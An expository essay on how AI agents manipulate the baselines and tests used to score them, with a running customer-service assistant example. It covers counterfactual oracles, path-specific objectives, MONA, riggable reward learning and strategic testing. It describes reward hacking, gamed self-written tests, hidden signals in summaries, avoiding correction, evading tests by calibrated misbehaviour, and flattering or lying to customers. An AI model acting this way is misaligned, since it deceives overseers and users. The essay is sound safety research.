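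This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on without the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that users saw individually. The customer-service company would have the same difficulty. Suppose it replaces the first rating with a prediction of how the customer would have rated an ordinary opening, and trains the predictor on chats with human staff. The prediction is 58, so steady help scores 22. If the company later retrains the predictor on the assistant's own chats, many of which began badly, the prediction might fall to 45. Steady help would then score 35 without being any better. The assistant's earlier chats would have changed the baseline through the training data, even though the current chat has no effect on its own prediction.

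Forecasts that change their own outcomes, like those of bank failures, need a different counterfactual. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding a forecaster only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. An automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and works out the reward. On all other occasions people read the answer, and the forecaster earns nothing. If $o$ is the forecast, $F$ the outcome, and $I_E$ is 1 when the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

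$$-I_E\,(F - o)^2.$$

The forecaster does best by reporting the average outcome it expects if nobody reads the forecast. Its answer cannot affect that outcome, so it has nothing to gain by influencing people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network. In their simulation, a published forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5 for this company, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what each company would have earned without a published forecast. The design gives up accuracy on published forecasts, which were wrong because publishing them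 changed the profits.

It also fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second forecaster the same question. The first may then predict an outcome that the second has influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model the agent uses for planning. This wastes no real answers but depends more on the model.

The squared-error reward is also the simplest example of rewarding truthful reports, as the Soviet bonus for honest targets did. Agents can defeat such schemes by trying repeatedly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies public rankings of AI models, where a developer can gain by entering near-identical copies of a model and benefiting from the luckiest one. It proposes a mechanism that weakens this incentive by using developers' own rankings of their models. But if models arrive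 one at a time, a developer could enter a copy, see how it does, and keep entering new copies, ranking each above the last, until one places high enough.

### Ignoring one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the agent's surroundings as they are and change which of its effects count in training. They focus on what they call delicate variables, such as a person's political beliefs. Designers can't easily specify what value such a variable should have, and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm.

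Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, $a$ the agent's action and $\bar a$ a default action. Ordinary training maximizes $U(a, Z(a))$, where $Z$ responds to what the agent does. A path-specific objective maximizes

$$U\big(a,\, Z(\bar a)\big).$$

The action still affects the score in every other way, but $Z$ takes the value it would have had under the default. The diagram for this objective has no arrow from the action to $Z$, so the agent has no control incentive over $Z$.

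In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. With a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing wouldn't increase that reward, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path, because it responds to where the person actually is.

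This differs from rewarding the agent for keeping $Z$ constant. An agent penalized whenever the person left the path would have a reason to stop them from leaving, as in the sushi-belt problem. Even freezing the scoring rule can give an agent an incentive to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues show this with agents that judge the future by their present reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by making its reward function easier to satisfy later, but it may foresee that a changed one would make it act differently. In the world of rocks and diamonds, it avoids the user who might correct it and keeps gathering rocks. A path-specific objective would also remove this incentive if it treated the reward function as delicate, because the calculation would then exclude all effects of changing that function.

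The designer still has to supply the default value of $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or holding $Z$ at its present value. The choice resembles the one between inaction and starting-state baselines, but here the value is only an input to a calculation, so the agent earns nothing by moving the real world towards it.

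They tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate. Each version slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift. Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations changed users' interests.

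Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the variable to be stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Suppose the designer of the customer-service assistant treats only the recorded first rating as delicate and uses 58 as its default value. Steady help scores $80 - 58 = 22$ and a slow start scores $76 - 58 = 18$, which is the right order. Now suppose the designer treats the customer's early mood as delicate instead, and a slow start lowers the last rating only by spoiling that mood. The calculation replaces the spoiled mood with a normal one, so a slow start also scores $80 - 58 = 22$. The assistant no longer has a reason either to upset customers or to avoid upsetting them.

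The objective is also difficult to estimate. After the first step, the same variable can carry both effects that should count and effects that shouldn't, and no experiment can give it two values at once. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide which variables are delicate, which may be an ethical question.

### An agent that writes its own tests

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path test to the training of language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for later rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over everything that produces them. MONA trains each step only on the reward for that step, so the agent has no incentive to prepare an easier comparison for itself. To encourage planning, this reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

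In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With the new method, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although both models had received the same rewards for each step. This pattern held on average over ten training runs per method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which made the setting artificial in that respect.

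The protection depends on the overseer approving a step because it looks sensible, not because of what it leads to. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them. Ordinary training taught it to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the new method prevented this. But the hidden signals returned when approval was based on letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result.

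This keeps the agent from discovering good plans whose early steps look pointless to its overseer, as one move did to experts when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. The method also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, so the programming model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

### When the agent learns what to aim for

Some agents learn their goal while they work, for example by asking people what they want. Their reference point is a whole reward function, and they may be able to choose which one they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this choice.

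Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a reward function. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The right reward function is then a fact about the environment, and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about it. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn,

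$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any point in the history onwards.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1.

| What the child believes | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
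| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

In the last case, the child picks a career by picking a parent. If the parents answer independently, the chance of each answer is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the average. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on whom the child asked, and no fact about the world determines which career is right.

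Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the table shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, if they allow a large enough set of possible environments. Both processes lead to the same best behaviour, so switching to the uninfluenceable one doesn't fix any problems with how the agent acts. For the child with independent parents, the construction also needs odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

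Unriggability is the independence condition applied to goals, but a chess example shows that it is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. When a designer subtracts a number from a score, only the average of that number matters, whereas the effect of a goal also depends on the situation in which the agent pursues it, and the agent can choose which goal it will have in each situation.

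Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, and knows that she will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child still asks her, because that earns $10 - 1 = 9$ instead of 1, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. In a small simulated world where both parents would say doctor, an agent learned not to ask either of them. It stayed officially undecided and pursued money, which gave it 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

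Designers can stop an agent from moving the reference point by defining it as what it would have been without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an agent that follows them exactly. If the goal is what somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can put its own goal in the envelope. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can't change the goal by changing what's in the envelope.

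In the simulation, the researchers used the answer the agent would have received by going straight to the mother as the reference point. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent asked the mother and earned 5.0. But the mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose her as the default, so this design protects whatever default a designer picks, whether good or bad.

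It also requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A company that wants to correct its assistant's goals while the assistant is in use therefore has to accept some risk that the assistant will influence the corrections.

### Control groups that leak

A control group that runs at the same time as the agent doesn't rely on old records or uncertain models, but the agent can still influence it. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform showed some users more recent content. Users in the control group also began to consume more of it, even though their algorithm had not changed. Both algorithms learned from the same pool of data, so data from the new one also trained the old one.

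Li and colleagues prove that such data sharing can make the worse of two algorithms look better. An algorithm that always repeats whatever has worked best so far can get stuck on a poor choice, and its losses then grow in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, it learns from the other's experiments without incurring their losses, and its total loss stays below a fixed amount. Sharing doesn't have this effect when the worse algorithm's fault is too much experimenting.

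Suppose one version of the customer-service assistant tries new replies on some customers and another never does. If each learned only from its own data, they would solve 78% and 65% of problems, respectively. With shared data, they might solve 78% and 80%, and the company would choose the version that never experiments. Li and colleagues suggest watching overall results as the company moves more users to the apparent winner. If results get worse, the company probably chose the worse version.

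Training each version on separate data would remove the leak, but each would learn from fewer customers, and the company would have to maintain two sets of models. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a related bias. Alternating the two versions over time avoids splitting the customers, but seasonal changes and delayed effects distort the comparison.

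### Tests that nobody can predict

Random selection can also protect tests if the agent can't tell which occasions are tests. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant wants to write insecure code once it is released. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if it passes them all.

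If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time in all circumstances, it would almost never pass. A clean record would reduce the probability that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If it recognized every test, it would always pass, and a clean record would leave that probability at 50%.

Hiding the tests helps, but less than the first calculation suggests, because a strategic assistant can choose how often to misbehave. Suppose it can't tell tests from use and wants to write as much insecure code in use as possible. Its best strategy is to write insecure code in about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, writes insecure code about ten times. A clean record therefore reduces the probability of misalignment only to 27%. Hiding the tests also discourages a model from concealing an ability but doesn't prevent it, because a model that can't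 recognize a test has to conceal the ability from its users as well.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, treats the developer as the strategic party. A developer who knows which kinds of task an evaluator will use can train for those and neglect the rest. The paper proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out tasks that matter. The proof constructs a case in which one missing task is very important, so published tests need not fail this badly in practice.

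The proposed alternative is to draw one task at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer then does best by training for every task that might come up, weighted by how likely each seems. This can include abilities that the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer believes the evaluator might test them.

A single task gives a very noisy score, and using more tasks reveals more about what the evaluator cares about. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks in each round from a world of $N$ tasks, the loss to society after $t$ rounds is at most

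$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + N},$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that any task can show between two models. The loss can't exceed $B$ in any case, so the bound is informative only while $kt$ is less than a third of $N$. With 400 tasks, that is 133 weeks at one task a week but only 33 weeks at four. Four tasks would halve the random error in each score.

Truong and colleagues find that evaluators can recover by continually adding the kinds of task they had missed. In a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions, the evaluator knew about only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing unless the evaluator made corrections, in which case it rose and then fell. Faster correction let the evaluator reveal more tasks. Real evaluators may be too slow for this, since the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders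 to check.

Another option is to make leaks less valuable. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English language models, treats training on leaked test questions as a game between developers. Its analysis favours tests where leaked questions give a smaller advantage, or where training on them damages the model more.

### Redesigning the assistant's score

The company's original score compares the last rating with one taken after the first reply. An agent earns 20 for steady help and 36 for a slow start.

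The obvious repair is to ask for the first rating before the assistant says anything, so that its opening reply can't affect that rating. Customers then give a first rating of 50, so steady help now earns $80 - 50 = 30$ and a slow start earns $76 - 50 = 26$.

But customers can come back. Suppose the assistant solves only half the problem, and the customer leaves at 70. They return at 40 and leave the second chat at 74. The assistant earns $20 + 34 = 54$ across the two chats, more than it would for solving the problem at once. As with the mood chatbot, the first chat lowered the starting point for the second.

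The company therefore stops using arrival ratings. It sends a random tenth of new customers to human staff before the assistant interacts with them, and surveys everyone a week after their first contact. The staff's customers average 70. The assistant now scores 10 for steady help, 6 for a slow start and 4 for half a solution.

The assistant can still influence the baseline if it can pass difficult chats to the staff who serve the control group. Suppose doing so lowers its own customers' average to 78 but overloads the staff, so that the control group's average falls to 64. The assistant's score, which is the gap between the two averages, rises to 14. The original diagram would not have shown this effect because it left out the staff's workload. If separate staff serve the control group, that group's average stays at 70 and the assistant's score is 8.

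| Score for each customer | Steady help | Slow start | Half a solution | Passing chats on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last rating minus rating after first reply | 20 | 36 | 34 | 18 |
| Last rating minus rating on arrival | 30 | 26 | 54 | 28 |
| Rating after a week minus control group, shared staff | 10 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Rating after a week minus control group, separate staff | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Rating after a week, no reference point | 80 | 76 | 74 | 78 |

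(For half a solution, the top row assumes that a helpful first reply adds 10 points in each chat.)

The control group has a price. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, then with 900 customers for the assistant and 100 for the staff, the standard error of the measured benefit is

$$20\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{900} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 2.1.$$

If the measured benefit is 10 points, the true benefit could easily be 6 or 14. Splitting the customers evenly would reduce the standard error to 1.3, but five times as many people would go without the assistant.

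The last row of the table suggests a simpler way to train the assistant. The rating after a week ranks the four policies in the same order as the protected comparison, so the company can train on that rating alone and give the assistant no reference point to move. The company needs the control group only to find out how much the assistant is worth, for example when deciding what to pay for it. The control group still needs its own staff. If the staff were shared, a company that chose between versions by their measured benefit would favour any version that happened to overload them.

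None of these changes protects the final rating. An assistant could still raise it by flattering customers or by falsely telling them that a refund is on its way. To catch the false claims, the company would have to check whether the refunds arrived.
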